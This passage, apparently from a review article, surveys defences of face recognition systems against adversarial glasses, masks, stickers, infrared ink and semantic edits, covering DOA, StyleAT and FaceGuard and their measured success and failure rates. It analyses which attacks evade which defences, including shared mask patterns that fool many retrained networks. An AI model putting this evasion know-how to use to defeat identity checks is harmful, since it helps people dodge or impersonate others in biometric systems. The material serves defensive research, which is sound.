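DOA keeps the min-max structure of adversarial training and changes what the simulated attacker may do. The attacker chooses a position for a rectangle of fixed size and can then paint anything inside it. Wu and colleagues call this a rectangular occlusion attack. In symbols, the developer solves

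min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over l, δ of L( f(xᵢ + M_l·δ), yᵢ )

θ stands for the network's parameters, and M_l is the mask for a rectangle at position l. The other symbols mean the same as in PGD training. δ can set any pixel inside the rectangle to any brightness from 0 to 255, so in effect the only limits are the rectangle's size and shape.

Nobody can search all positions and all patterns together, so Wu and colleagues split the problem. Starting from a model that already recognises clean photographs, DOA treats each training image as follows:

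1. Lay a plain grey rectangle over the image at one position and calculate the loss.
2. Slide the rectangle to every other position and do the same, then keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, leaving the rest of the image alone, to find a pattern that raises the loss further.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image, with the person's correct identity as the label.

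As an illustration, suppose the network gives Anna's clean photograph a 95% probability of being Anna (a loss of 0.05). A grey rectangle over her chin lowers the probability to 90% (a loss of 0.11), and one over her eyes lowers it to 40% (a loss of 0.92). If no other position does more damage, DOA keeps the rectangle over her eyes and optimises its pattern, which might lower the probability to 2% (a loss of 3.9). DOA then trains the network on this image, still labelled as Anna. The most damaging position can change as the network improves, so DOA repeats the search each time the photograph comes up in training.

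The grey rectangle only removes information, whereas the optimised pattern can also add misleading information, so the most damaging position may differ between the two. If it does, DOA trains on a somewhat weaker attack than the formula specifies. An exact search would have to optimise a pattern at every position. A 100 × 50 rectangle fits into a 224 × 224 image in 21,875 positions, so 50 optimisation steps at each would take more than a million passes through the network for a single photograph.

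### A shortcut that tests 30 positions

Even with plain grey rectangles, trying every position would take 21,875 passes per image. The amount of computation required is an obstacle in this kind of work. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) left adversarial training out of its comparison partly because training on all possible patches required slightly more computation than the team could manage, even though its images were far smaller.

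Wu and colleagues' faster version uses the gradient of the loss to draw up a shortlist. It computes the gradient with respect to every pixel of the unaltered photograph, which takes one pass forward through the network and one back. The score of a position is the total magnitude of the gradient inside the rectangle:

score(l) = magnitude of ∇ₓL(f(x), y), taken over the pixels where M_l = 1

A high score means the network's answer is sensitive to the pixels there. The method lays the grey rectangle over each of the 30 highest-scoring positions and picks the one with the highest loss, which takes about 30 passes instead of thousands.

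The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but a grey rectangle is a large change, so the scores alone could be misleading. Testing the 30 candidates with a real rectangle corrects some of the errors, but it cannot find a damaging position outside those 30. Neighbouring positions also share most of their pixels and have similar scores, so many of the candidates could be near copies of one another unless the search spaces them out.

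Choosing the rectangle's position makes the attack stronger and also concentrates it on "vulnerable" locations during training, according to *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), which applies the same idea to image classifiers in general. A rectangle at a random position would often land on the background or a cheek, where the network would learn little from it.

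### Settings and results

Wu and colleagues trained face models with two rectangles, one of 100 × 50 pixels and one of 70 × 70. These cover 10.0% and 9.8% of the image, more than the 6.5% that the eyeglass frames cover. The researchers optimised the pattern for 30 or 50 steps and fine-tuned the network for five epochs, or passes through the training photographs.

The released model with the 70 × 70 rectangle was trained with the exhaustive search, 50 steps and a step size of 4. If that means four brightness levels per step, a pixel can go from mid-grey to black or white in 32 steps, so 50 steps can reach any colour, while 30 fall just short of the extremes. Each training image needs many more passes through the network than in Yang and colleagues' PGD training, which used nine steps, but starting from an already trained model keeps the number of epochs small.

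DOA clearly outperformed both adversarial training and smoothing against the eyeglass frames, even though Wu and colleagues compared it with the most robust variant of each. They present these results as curves, so exact accuracies have to be read off a graph. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (2023), which proposes a different defence, reports an accuracy of about 85% for DOA on the ten-person dataset but doesn't specify the strength of the attack. At that rate, DOA would identify about 400 of 470 photographs correctly, more than twice as many as norm-bounded training did under strong attack. It would still make about 70 errors, compared with five for the undefended model on clean photographs.

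A difference of one or two percentage points between versions of DOA, whether between the two rectangles or between 30 and 50 steps, could easily be chance. With 470 photographs and an accuracy of 85%, sampling error alone is about three points in either direction. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the photographs show the same person.

Wu and colleagues describe models trained with DOA as highly robust against the physical attacks they studied. They also tested DOA against patches covering up to 20% of the image, about twice the area of either training rectangle. A square patch covering 20% would measure about 100 × 100 pixels and could hide much of a face, so a model would probably make some mistakes even if the patch were blank.

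Knowing about DOA helps an attacker less than knowing about a filter or a detector, because DOA has no separate component to get around. The defence is entirely in the network's parameters, so a white-box attacker who follows the network's gradients already accounts for it. *RADAP* (2023), another paper on defending face recognition against patches, compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks and found that DOA performed consistently under both. DOA's robustness therefore does not seem to come from hiding useful gradients from the attacker, which often makes defences look better than they are. An attacker can still look for a kind of object that the training did not prepare the network for.

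### Why a rectangle can stand in for glasses

It is not obvious that training with rectangles should help against glasses. For squares, Chiang and colleagues argue that protection against every pattern in the square also covers any smaller shape that fits inside, because an attacker who may repaint the whole square may also repaint only part of it. A sticker smaller than 70 × 70 pixels would meet that condition. Eyeglass frames probably do not, because they stretch across most of the face and a 100 × 50 rectangle is less than half as wide as the image.

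The more likely explanation is that DOA changes which parts of the face the network relies on. If the network identified Anna mainly by her eyes, the search would keep placing the rectangle there, and the loss would stay high until the network also learned to use her nose, mouth and jaw. Once the network uses several regions, a pattern confined to one of them affects the answer less, whatever the pattern's shape. Glasses frames also lie over the eyes, where the search is likely to place the rectangle often. Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

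Chiang and colleagues offer some independent evidence that robustness can carry over from one patch shape to another. They trained networks to resist square patches and calculated certified accuracy, the share of images they could prove the network would classify correctly despite any patch of a given shape and size. On small colour photographs of objects, with 25-pixel patches, certified accuracy was 30.3% against squares, 30.1% against diamonds and 29.0% against straight lines. It fell to 25.1% against rectangles, some of which had slightly more pixels. On handwritten digits, however, it dropped from 59.7% against squares to 32.4% against lines.

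The two results for lines are the most relevant here because a line, like a pair of frames, is long and thin and does not fit inside the training square. The protection carried over almost completely in one case and fell by nearly half in the other. Both results come from tiny images and a different training method, so they show that protection can transfer from a compact shape to a long one, but they can't be used to predict how much would transfer on faces.

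The rectangular shape may not be essential. Wu and colleagues also released a face model trained on circles 80 pixels in diameter. Such a circle covers about 5,030 pixels, nearly the same area as the two rectangles.

### Ten people, digital frames and one kind of attack

The experiment is much easier for the defender than most real uses of face recognition. With ten people, a damaged photograph of Anna only has to look more like Anna than like nine others. If glasses lower her similarity score to 0.20 and the next person scores 0.10, a closed-set system that chooses the best match still names her correctly, but an open-set system with a threshold of 0.35 rejects her. The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a phone or a border gate would recognise someone in adversarial glasses.

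Chance features of a small dataset can also strongly affect test results. One of Sharif and colleagues' three wearers could evade their ten-person model only with oversized frames that covered 10% of the image. The researchers suspected that the model associated glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs. A similar coincidence could make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is, and ten people are too few to average it out.

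Later tests on larger or different systems gave mixed results. In FACESEC, DOA co-author Liang Tong and colleagues used DOA to retrain five closed-set networks on images of 100 people. The VGGFace model still identified more than 70% of faces correctly under frame and sticker attacks, but DOA did not protect every network equally well. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) found that DOA gave little protection to an open-set ArcFace system and reduced its clean accuracy from 88.9% to 79.6%. However, that version was trained against a much weaker attack, which could change a pixel by at most 20 brightness levels, in ten steps of two.

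Wu and colleagues measured only dodging. In a closed-set system, every successful impersonation is also a misidentification, so a model that resists the strongest possible dodging attack must resist impersonation at least as well. This doesn't hold for open-set systems, where the attacker only has to raise one similarity score above a threshold.

Nobody wore the glasses in these experiments either. Printing would probably weaken the pattern. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a perturbation, its pixels changed by an average of 22.9 brightness levels. But the pasted frames and DOA's training rectangles are both flat, unlike real glasses, so the study doesn't show how well the protection would work in front of a camera.

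## Does trained robustness carry over to other attacks?

An attacker who discovers that a system resists patterned glasses can wear a patterned mask instead. DOA's training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist the mask too, so researchers have tested whether trained robustness carries over to other accessories, other networks, infrared cameras and realistic edits to the whole face. It did in some cases but not others, depending on the network as well as the attack.

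### Frames, stickers and masks on five networks

Tong and colleagues designed FACESEC so that a tester can vary one feature of an attack at a time. They describe each attack along four dimensions:

- **Perturbation:** what the attacker changes in the picture.
- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, its training data, both or neither.
- **Goal:** dodging or impersonation.
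- **Capability:** whether the attacker can design a new pattern for every photograph or has to make one pattern work on many.

They tested four perturbations. One is PGD noise over the whole image, with a cap of 8 brightness levels. The others simulate eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and cloth masks, and inside these objects the attacker may use any colour. The mask attack was new. Coarse cloth cannot carry a finely printed pattern, so the attacker only chooses colours for a grid of 8 × 16 cells. The simulation enlarges the grid to 80 × 160 pixels and bends its left and right halves to fit the face. The attacked image is

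x + M·T(δ)

where δ holds the 128 colours and T does the enlarging and bending. Each cell measures 10 × 10 pixels before bending. The attacker therefore controls only 384 numbers (three for each colour), whereas frames covering 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image would give them nearly 10,000.

For an attacker who must reuse one pattern on N photographs, the problem becomes

max over δ of [ min over i of L( f(xᵢ + M·δ), yᵢ ) ]

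At each step the attacker improves the pattern on whichever photograph it currently affects least.

The five target systems were VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models of increasing depth (ArcFace18, ArcFace50 and ArcFace101). For closed-set tests, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned each network to recognise 100 people and tested it on one photograph of each person. For open-set tests, they compared pairs of LFW photographs, using a threshold that gave a false match rate of one in 1,000.

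The table gives dodging success rates against the undefended closed-set systems. Each cell shows the lowest and highest rate among the five networks.

| Attack | Attacker knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD noise | 40–87% | 51–92% | 81–100% | 94–100% |
| Eyeglass frames | 3–23% | 3–28% | 26–90% | 98–100% |
| Stickers | 0–5% | 1–6% | 8–92% | 94–100% |
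| Face masks | 26–30% | 32–42% | 54–83% | 99–100% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, every attack worked almost every time. With less knowledge, the worn objects did much worse than PGD noise, and stickers hardly worked at all. Knowing the architecture made a large difference. Stickers succeeded against FaceNet 92% of the time when the attacker knew its architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only its training data. This gap may overstate how much knowing the architecture alone helps, because each closed-set network started from publicly available weights. If the attacker's copy started from the same weights, the attacker also knew much of what the network had learned.

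Impersonation was harder. Attackers with no knowledge of the target succeeded with worn objects in at most 2% of attempts on closed-set systems. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded in 50% to 100%, and the two deeper ArcFace models were the most resistant.

Open-set systems were more vulnerable than closed-set systems to some attacks but not all. An attacker who knew nothing about VGGFace could use frames to dodge its open-set version 79% of the time, compared with 23% for the closed-set version. PGD noise succeeded less often against the open-set version (26%) than against the closed-set version (40%).

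Masks were also unusually effective when one pattern had to work on 20 photographs. On closed-set systems, they succeeded 56% to 91% of the time, compared with 2% to 62% for eyeglass frames. On open-set systems, a shared mask pattern succeeded at least 92% of the time. These simulated results suggest that someone could print one design and give it to many people.

### Masks defeat most of the retrained networks

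Tong and colleagues retrained the five closed-set networks with DOA and repeated the dodging attacks. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the networks.

VGGFace, the network on which Wu and colleagues had developed DOA, kept its resistance to frames and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but protected considerably less well against frames and stickers. With 100 test photographs, the 24% could be off by about eight points either way, which is far too little to explain the contrast.

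A mask differs from DOA's rectangles in its texture, its size and the part of the face it covers. Texture is unlikely to be the cause of the failure, because DOA's training let the attacker choose every pixel in a rectangle, which already allowed for coarse blocks. Size alone does not explain the failure on VGGFace either, because VGGFace resisted stickers that cover about 20% of the image, compared with about 25% for the mask.

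The remaining possible explanation is the attack's position on the face. A mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw together, whereas stickers on the cheeks and forehead leave all the main features visible. If DOA teaches a network to rely on the lower face when something covers the eyes, a mask hides the features the network learned to use. This explanation fits the VGGFace results, but nobody has tested it directly.

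Some of the damage probably comes from covering the face rather than from the colours. Tong and colleagues do not report how well the networks recognised people in plain masks, but masks designed with no knowledge of the target succeeded at nearly the same rate, 26% to 30%, on five quite different undefended networks. If the patterns had exploited particular weaknesses, the rates would probably have varied more, as they did for the frames. If covering the lower face alone causes about a quarter of identifications to fail, the retrained FaceNet resisted nearly all of the additional effect of the adversarial colours, and the other four networks did not.

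### Why might the same training protect one network and not another?

DOA uses the network's own loss to build its rectangles, so two networks can receive very different training images from the same photographs. If the rectangles mostly covered the mouth and chin for FaceNet but the eyes for VGGFace, training would make FaceNet more robust to masks and VGGFace more robust to glasses, which is roughly what the retest found. Recording where the rectangles landed would be an easy way to check this explanation, but Tong and colleagues do not report their positions.

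The networks also differed in their initial training. VGGFace and FaceNet were trained with a triplet loss on two different datasets, and the ArcFace models with the ArcFace loss on MS-Celeb-1M. Training can change robustness even when the architecture stays the same. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) made small, realistic edits to computer-generated faces and measured how many of the faces undefended models still identified. A FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace identified 76.9% of the 5,000 attacked faces, and one trained on VGGFace2 identified 71.0%. ArcFace identified 84.9%. The FACESEC comparison of architectures is therefore partly a comparison of how the networks were trained.

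The mask attack may simply have got stuck on the retrained FaceNet, which would be less reassuring. The attacker adjusts the colours by following the network's gradients, and retraining sometimes makes gradients less informative without making the network more robust. To check, a tester could build masks on another retrained network and transfer them to FaceNet, or search for colours without using gradients.

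A network's fragility before training also does not reliably predict how it will respond to DOA. Undefended FaceNet was the easiest of the five networks to fool with shared mask patterns, yet it gained the most protection against masks. Developers cannot assume that DOA will work the same way on different networks, so they have to test the trained model against each accessory that matters.

### Printed glasses in front of an infrared camera

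The FACESEC tests were all digital. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (ESORICS security conference, 2023), Cohen and Sharif photographed people wearing real glasses under near-infrared light, which is just beyond the visible range. Systems that control access to phones and computers often use near-infrared cameras because they work in the dark. Some researchers had expected these systems to be harder to fool, since infrared images have one brightness channel instead of three colours and vary less with the lighting.

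The systems in the study compare an infrared photograph with a gallery of ordinary photographs and name the person with the most similar embedding. They have no verification threshold, so an attacker dodges recognition when the system names someone else. Cohen and Sharif took 358 people from a public dataset and enrolled three volunteers, who acted as the attackers. They printed grey patterns, attached them to 3D frames and took ten photographs of each volunteer in each pair of glasses. They needed a separate pattern for each model and each goal. The patterns had to tolerate small changes in pose and fit, and the printer could reproduce only part of the range from black to white.

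The glasses worked well anyway. Across six models, 98.33% of dodging attempts and 77.77% of impersonation attempts succeeded.

Cohen and Sharif made LightCNN-Rob, the only one of the six models with a defence, by fine-tuning LightCNN-DVG with DOA for ten epochs. LightCNN-DVG was the most accurate of the full-gallery models. The table compares the two models. The simulated attacks used far more photographs than the worn ones.

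| | LightCNN-DVG, undefended | LightCNN-Rob, trained with DOA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.80% | 99.56% |
| Simulated dodging success | 100% | 100% |
| Worn dodging success | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Simulated impersonation success | 91.0% | 52.7% |
| Worn impersonation success | 29 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

DOA hindered impersonation but did almost nothing against dodging. The 36.66% success rate for worn impersonation attacks is less precise than it looks because it comes from only three pairs of volunteers and targets. One volunteer passed as the target in all ten photographs, another in one and the third in none. One of the undefended models also resisted one volunteer completely. The drop from 91.0% to 52.7% in simulation is better evidence that the defence had an effect.

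The similarity scores help to explain why the results differ between dodging and impersonation. When simulated glasses dodged LightCNN-DVG, the wrong person's score exceeded the right person's by 0.50 on average. With DOA, the gap fell to 0.36, which was still ample. In impersonation, the target's average lead over the attacker's true identity fell from 0.34 to 0.09. DOA apparently weakened the glasses in both cases, but only impersonation was close enough to failing for this to affect the outcome.

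Attackers did not need to know about the defence. Glasses made for the undefended LightCNN-DVG succeeded at dodging LightCNN-Rob in 63% of photographs and at impersonation in 30%, not far below the 37% impersonation rate for glasses made with full knowledge of the defence.

These results are much worse than the roughly 85% accuracy that DOA achieved against simulated glasses in the visible-light test with ten people. Cohen and Sharif applied DOA to the infrared model itself, so the defence did not have to carry over from visible light. Their gallery was also much larger, their model compared embeddings instead of choosing among trained classes, and their glasses covered 8% of the image instead of 6.5%. Any of these differences, rather than the camera, could have made dodging easier.

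### Infrared-absorbing ink instead of glasses

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, tested the same kind of DOA-trained model against four patches of infrared-absorbing ink, which the camera records as dark shapes on the skin. The attacker optimises the outline and position of the patches, which have no pattern inside them. This separates shape from texture, which neither glasses nor masks do.

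In simulation, DOA helped against dodging with ink but barely affected impersonation. On the three datasets, dodging success rates fell from 85%, 84% and 90% with LightCNN-DVG to 63%, 43% and 79% with LightCNN-Rob, while impersonation rates went from 33%, 38% and 65% to 35%, 32% and 62%. Cohen and Sharif found the opposite pattern with glasses.

The two studies also report different results for glasses. Cohen and Sharif reported success rates of 100% for dodging and 53% for impersonation. When Xie and colleagues reran the attack on the same dataset with full knowledge of LightCNN-Rob, the rates were 61% and 14%. Their version of the attack was probably weaker, since it also did much worse at impersonation against the undefended model.

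In their physical test, the defended model, LightCNN-Rob, looked worse than the undefended LightCNN-DVG. In video of a person moving their head, adversarial glasses fooled LightCNN-Rob in 79% of frames and LightCNN-DVG in 23%. Even ink applied at random fooled LightCNN-Rob in 50% of frames, compared with 14% for LightCNN-DVG. Each figure comes from about 350 frames of a 35-second video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the difference could be peculiar to the wearer or the session. Still, the result suggests that training on optimised rectangles does not necessarily make a model more tolerant of ordinary marks on the skin.

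### Training against realistic edits of the whole face

Glasses, masks and ink leave most of the face unchanged. A semantic attack alters the whole picture in ways that look natural, such as making the person slightly older, turning the head or changing the light. Shapira and colleagues developed StyleAT to defend against these edits, and they believe it is the first such defence designed for face recognition.

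The attack used in training, BoundStyle, relies on an image generator called StyleGAN3. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture of a face, and similar codes produce similar faces. BoundStyle finds the code l that reproduces the attacker's photograph and then looks for a small change δ to it:

minimise over δ: sim( F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(x_e)) ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

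G is the generator, C crops and aligns the face, F computes the embedding, and x_e is the stored photograph of the same person. The attack runs PGD on the latent code instead of the pixels, and β limits how far the face may change. Shapira and colleagues examined the edits BoundStyle found at the largest β. The most common directions corresponded to ageing, lighting and nose shape, smoother skin, head pose and face width.

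A full attack takes 30 steps, which would be too slow for training, so StyleAT uses three. At the largest limit, the three-step attack still reduced an undefended ResNet's accuracy on LFW to 51%, compared with 40% for the full attack.

StyleAT fine-tunes an existing face model on a weighted sum of three triplet losses:

L = λ₁·L_clean + λ₂·L_semantic + λ₃·L_pixel

L_clean uses ordinary photographs and protects clean accuracy. L_semantic uses faces edited with BoundStyle. L_pixel adds PGD noise on top of those edited faces. For ResNet the weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Each loss has the form

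max( 0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ )

where a is the anchor photograph, which the attack alters in the semantic and pixel losses. The photograph p shows the same person, n shows someone else, and μ is the required margin.

After altering the anchor, StyleAT chooses the hardest negative as n, which is the most similar photograph of a different person in the batch. Suppose an edited photograph of Anna scores 0.30 against her other photograph, and the margin is 0.10. If a stranger's photograph scores 0.00 against the edited one, the sum is negative, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing. If it scores 0.25, the loss is 0.05 and training pushes the network to separate the two people better.

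The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet when the attacker knows the finished model. StyleAT did not use DiffPrivate in training. DiffPrivate is a semantic attack built on a diffusion model, a different kind of image generator. Larger limits allow stronger edits, but the limits for the two attacks are on different scales.

| Test set | Defence | Clean | BoundStyle, limit 2 | BoundStyle, limit 3 | DiffPrivate, limit 4 | DiffPrivate, limit 6 |
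|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | None | 99.1% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 71.8% | 33.8% |
| LFW | DOA | 99.1% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| LFW | StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 47.2% |
| VGG-Face | None | 100.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 17.4% |
| VGG-Face | DOA | 99.4% | 55.8% | 28.9% | 38.1% | 16.1% |
| VGG-Face | StyleAT | 100.0% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

On LFW, at the largest edit, the undefended ResNet still matched 39.5% of pairs, the DOA version 35.4% and the StyleAT version 50.7%. StyleAT's 11-point gain is more than twice the standard error expected with 216 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and StyleAT kept clean accuracy intact. DOA's four-point loss alone could easily be due to chance. But at the largest edit DOA also did worse than no defence on VGG-Face, and on both datasets with a second network, RepVGG, so it probably does slight harm here.

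StyleAT's advantage on VGG-Face nearly vanished at the largest edit, where it scored 35.3% against 34.6%, a difference of one pair out of 156. At limit 2, its gain on VGG-Face was about six points, compared with more than 13 on LFW.

The largest edits may also be too large to be fair tests. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants recognised about 85% of unedited matching pairs, but only 65% with BoundStyle at limit 1 and 33% at limit 3. If people say the edited face belongs to someone else two thirds of the time, it is debatable whether the model should still match it. Shapira and colleagues describe these settings as stress tests. At limit 1, StyleAT reduced missed pairs on LFW from about 14 to five out of 216, a smaller gain in percentage points but perhaps a more relevant one.

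### How much did StyleAT generalise?

Training against faint noise accounts for most of the gain against DiffPrivate, a gain that at first looks like the best evidence in this area that training can protect against an unfamiliar attack. DiffPrivate leaves faint noise in the picture along with its visible edits, and the pixel loss trains the network against such noise. On LFW at limit 6, robust accuracy rose from 33.8% to 47.2% with the pixel loss, but only to 38.0% when Shapira and colleagues removed it. About nine of the 13 points therefore came from training against noise, and about four from training against semantic edits.

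DOA's results are consistent with this. At several limits, it improved resistance to DiffPrivate almost as much as StyleAT did, although its rectangles look nothing like a change of age or expression. Both methods train on optimised pixel patterns, which may explain the gain.

The pixel loss changed resistance to BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction. Combining the two kinds of training caused no noticeable trade-off between them.

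The protection from filters depended even more clearly on the attack. DiffPure, which adds noise to a photograph and then cleans it with a diffusion model, improved ResNet's accuracy by up to 37 points against DiffPrivate but reduced it by up to six points against BoundStyle. Ordinary filters such as JPEG compression added up to 32 points against DiffPrivate and at most six against BoundStyle. All these results are a best case for the filters, because the attacker knew the original network but not the defence.

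StyleAT also looked far stronger against that less informed attacker. With RepVGG on LFW, it matched 88.9% of pairs attacked with DiffPrivate at limit 6, but 50.0% when the attacker knew the retrained network. The undefended network matched 38.0%, so most of the apparent gain depended on the attacker lacking that knowledge.

Training each network took four days on eight graphics processors, and one-time preparation took about nine processor-days. Finding good loss weights took several runs. The attacks are also slow, taking about eight seconds per image for BoundStyle and 79 for DiffPrivate, so the evaluation used only 372 pairs, 216 from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face.

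The tests covered dodging but not impersonation, and their threshold allowed one false match in 100, which is 100 times the rate NIST permits. A stricter threshold would reject more of the edited faces. Searching a large gallery would probably be harder too. Pérez and colleagues found that the accuracy of undefended models under semantic attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities to around 70% with a million.

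StyleAT's threat model is also purely digital. The attacker edits an image file and submits it electronically. Shapira and colleagues explicitly exclude accessories worn in front of a camera, so their results are not direct evidence about patterned glasses. Pérez and colleagues found that all three of their models were more sensitive to adding, removing or changing eyeglasses than to changes in pose, age, smile or gender. Semantic training might reduce this sensitivity and make adversarial frames less effective. But a generator draws ordinary glasses, and nobody appears to have tested StyleAT against adversarial ones.

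### Which changes did trained robustness survive?

Trained robustness carried over best to attacks that differed in shape. VGGFace trained on rectangles resisted frames and stickers, and the infrared model gained some protection against dodging with irregular patches of ink. Neither result held for every network or attack goal. Coarse-textured masks defeated four of the five networks, though the part of the face they cover is a likelier cause than their texture.

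The evidence is thinner for a change of sensor, because no study trained a model in visible light and then attacked it in infrared. Cohen and Sharif applied DOA directly to an infrared model, and it did not stop real glasses from hiding their wearer. It would have added almost no protection for a watchlist, but some against impersonation.

Robustness carried over least well from local patterns to semantic edits, where DOA did not help and may have done harm. The exception was DiffPrivate, which contains the kind of faint noise that adversarial training already addresses. This suggests that developers should compare a new attack with the training attacks by what they have in common, rather than by how similar they look to a person. This is only a rough guide, since it would not have predicted that FaceNet would resist masks better than it resisted glasses.

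## Can a detector flag an adversarial face before matching?

Unlike DOA and StyleAT, which change the recognition model, a detector inspects each image before the system compares it with anyone. It gives the aligned image a suspicion score, and the system passes the image on for matching only if the score is below a set limit. Honest users who pass the check get the same similarity scores as before. But the detector can miss an attack or flag an honest user, and changing the limit reduces one error while increasing the other, as with the verification threshold.

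### What gives an attack away?

The most direct evidence of an attack is in the pixels, because an optimised pattern leaves traces that cameras do not normally produce. A detector can measure these traces with hand-built statistics, such as the image's entropy, or learn to recognise them from examples of real and attacked faces.

Other detectors use the recognition model's internal features, the numbers its layers compute before the embedding. An attacked photograph may look normal to a person but still produce unusual features, which a second classifier can learn to recognise.

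A detector can also clean the image, for example by smoothing or redrawing it, and measure how far the embedding moves:

disagreement(x) = 1 − sim( f(x), f(c(x)) )

Here c is the cleaning step. Suppose a genuine photograph of Anna and its cleaned copy have a similarity of 0.95, so the disagreement is 0.05. If an attacker had added faint noise to the photograph, cleaning would remove much of it and the embedding would move sharply back towards Anna's, perhaps giving a disagreement of 0.70. This signal is harder to use against adversarial glasses, because light cleaning leaves the frames in place and the two embeddings may still be similar. Cleaning strong enough to remove the frames also changes the embedding of someone in ordinary glasses.

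*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) compared its detector with several older ones on LFW. The test used six digital attacks and equal numbers of real and attacked faces, so guessing would score 50%. The older detectors had been trained on examples of all six attacks, while FaceGuard had been trained on none.

| Evidence used | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 56.8% | 51.0% |
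| Principal components of the pixels | 64.3% | 51.1% |
| Methods for finding hidden messages in images | 74.3% | 54.3% |
| Image transforms | 82.3% | 51.7% |
| Neural network trained on the pixels | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Internal features, support vector machine | 79.4% | 53.0% |
| Internal features, recurrent network | 70.1% | 53.8% |
| FaceGuard | 99.8% | 99.6% |

(The average for image transforms comes from the six individual results. The paper prints 87.0%, which does not match them.)

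Most of the older detectors did little better than guessing on at least one attack they had trained on. Deb and colleagues found that internal features mainly represent whose face it is and seem to contain little that distinguishes an attack. A plain neural network that took pixels as input did much better, but only on attacks included in its training.

### A live person in patterned glasses

Liveness checks, also called presentation attack detection, look for a live person, so they may accept a live person wearing adversarial glasses. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these checks analyse texture, looking for inconsistent edges, distorted colours, the moiré patterns of a screen or the casting marks on a mask. Printed frames may look odd enough to fail such a check, but the check isn't designed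 to detect them.

An attacker can also reduce this risk. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) reports that patterns fitted to the face's shape pass a commercial liveness check more consistently because they hardly change the face's depth. The optical attack in *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) also gets past some liveness checks. A liveness check and an adversarial detector therefore cover different threats, and a system may need both.

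### How FaceGuard trains without ready-made attacks

FaceGuard consists of a generator that makes attacks, a detector that learns to recognise them and a purifier that learns to undo them. Deb and colleagues trained the three networks together on CASIA-WebFace. For each batch of photographs, training works as follows:

1. The generator G takes a real photograph x and a list z of 128 random numbers, and produces a change G(x, z). Adding the change to the photograph gives an attacked image.
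2. FaceNet computes the embeddings of both images. Training rewards the generator for lowering their similarity, keeping the change small and making the result look like a real photograph.
3. The detector, a small network with four convolutional layers, learns to tell the real images from the attacked ones.
4. The purifier estimates the change and subtracts it. Training rewards it for restoring the original pixels and embedding, and for producing an image that the detector classes as real.

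A generator trained only on step 2 would make the same change to a photograph every time, and the detector could memorise it. Deb and colleagues therefore also reward variety:

diversity = ‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖₁ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁

The value is high when two lists of random numbers produce clearly different changes to the same photograph. The generator also keeps improving, so the attacks change each round.

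This variation over time was essential. When Deb and colleagues trained a detector only after they had finished training the generator, it scored 52.0% on AdvFaces, an attack that alters the eyes, nose and mouth. The detector trained alongside the generator scored 99.8%.

After training, the system discards the generator. An image with a suspicion score below 0.5 goes straight to the recognition model, and any other image goes through the purifier first. FaceGuard therefore never refuses anyone, and after a false alarm the system just matches a slightly altered photograph.

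### What FaceGuard achieved

Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on 9,164 real photographs from LFW, 19,962 from CelebA and 4,974 from FFHQ, plus six attacked copies of each photograph, one per attack. The attacks included FGSM and PGD noise, geometric warping and edits to facial attributes. Average detection accuracy was 99.81% on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ. On LFW, the detector wrongly flagged 28 real photographs (0.3%) and missed 46 of 54,984 attacked ones. Nearly all the attacked photographs it missed were warped faces.

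Recognition after purification was good but much less impressive. Deb and colleagues measured how many pairs of photographs of the same person ArcFace matched at a false match rate of one in 1,000:

| Defence | Honest pairs matched | Attacked pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82% | 34.27% |
| Best purifier applied to every image | 97.54% | 61.44% |
| FaceGuard | 99.81% | 77.46% |

FaceGuard made honest users lose only about 50 matches out of 484,514. The purifiers that alter every image caused far more losses, and Kilany and Mahfouz give this as their reason for purifying only flagged images. The detector caught nearly all the attacks, but more than a fifth of attacked pairs still failed to match, so detecting an altered face is evidently easier than recovering the person's identity.

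These results are weak evidence about patterned glasses, because all six attacks were digital dodging attacks. FaceGuard was not tested on worn accessories or against impersonation. The generator's training also favours small changes, and norm-bounded adversarial training was weak against glasses for the same reason. Deb and colleagues noticed that the detector tended to miss attacks on partly covered faces, such as those of people in hats, so it may also miss attacks that use accessories worn on the face.

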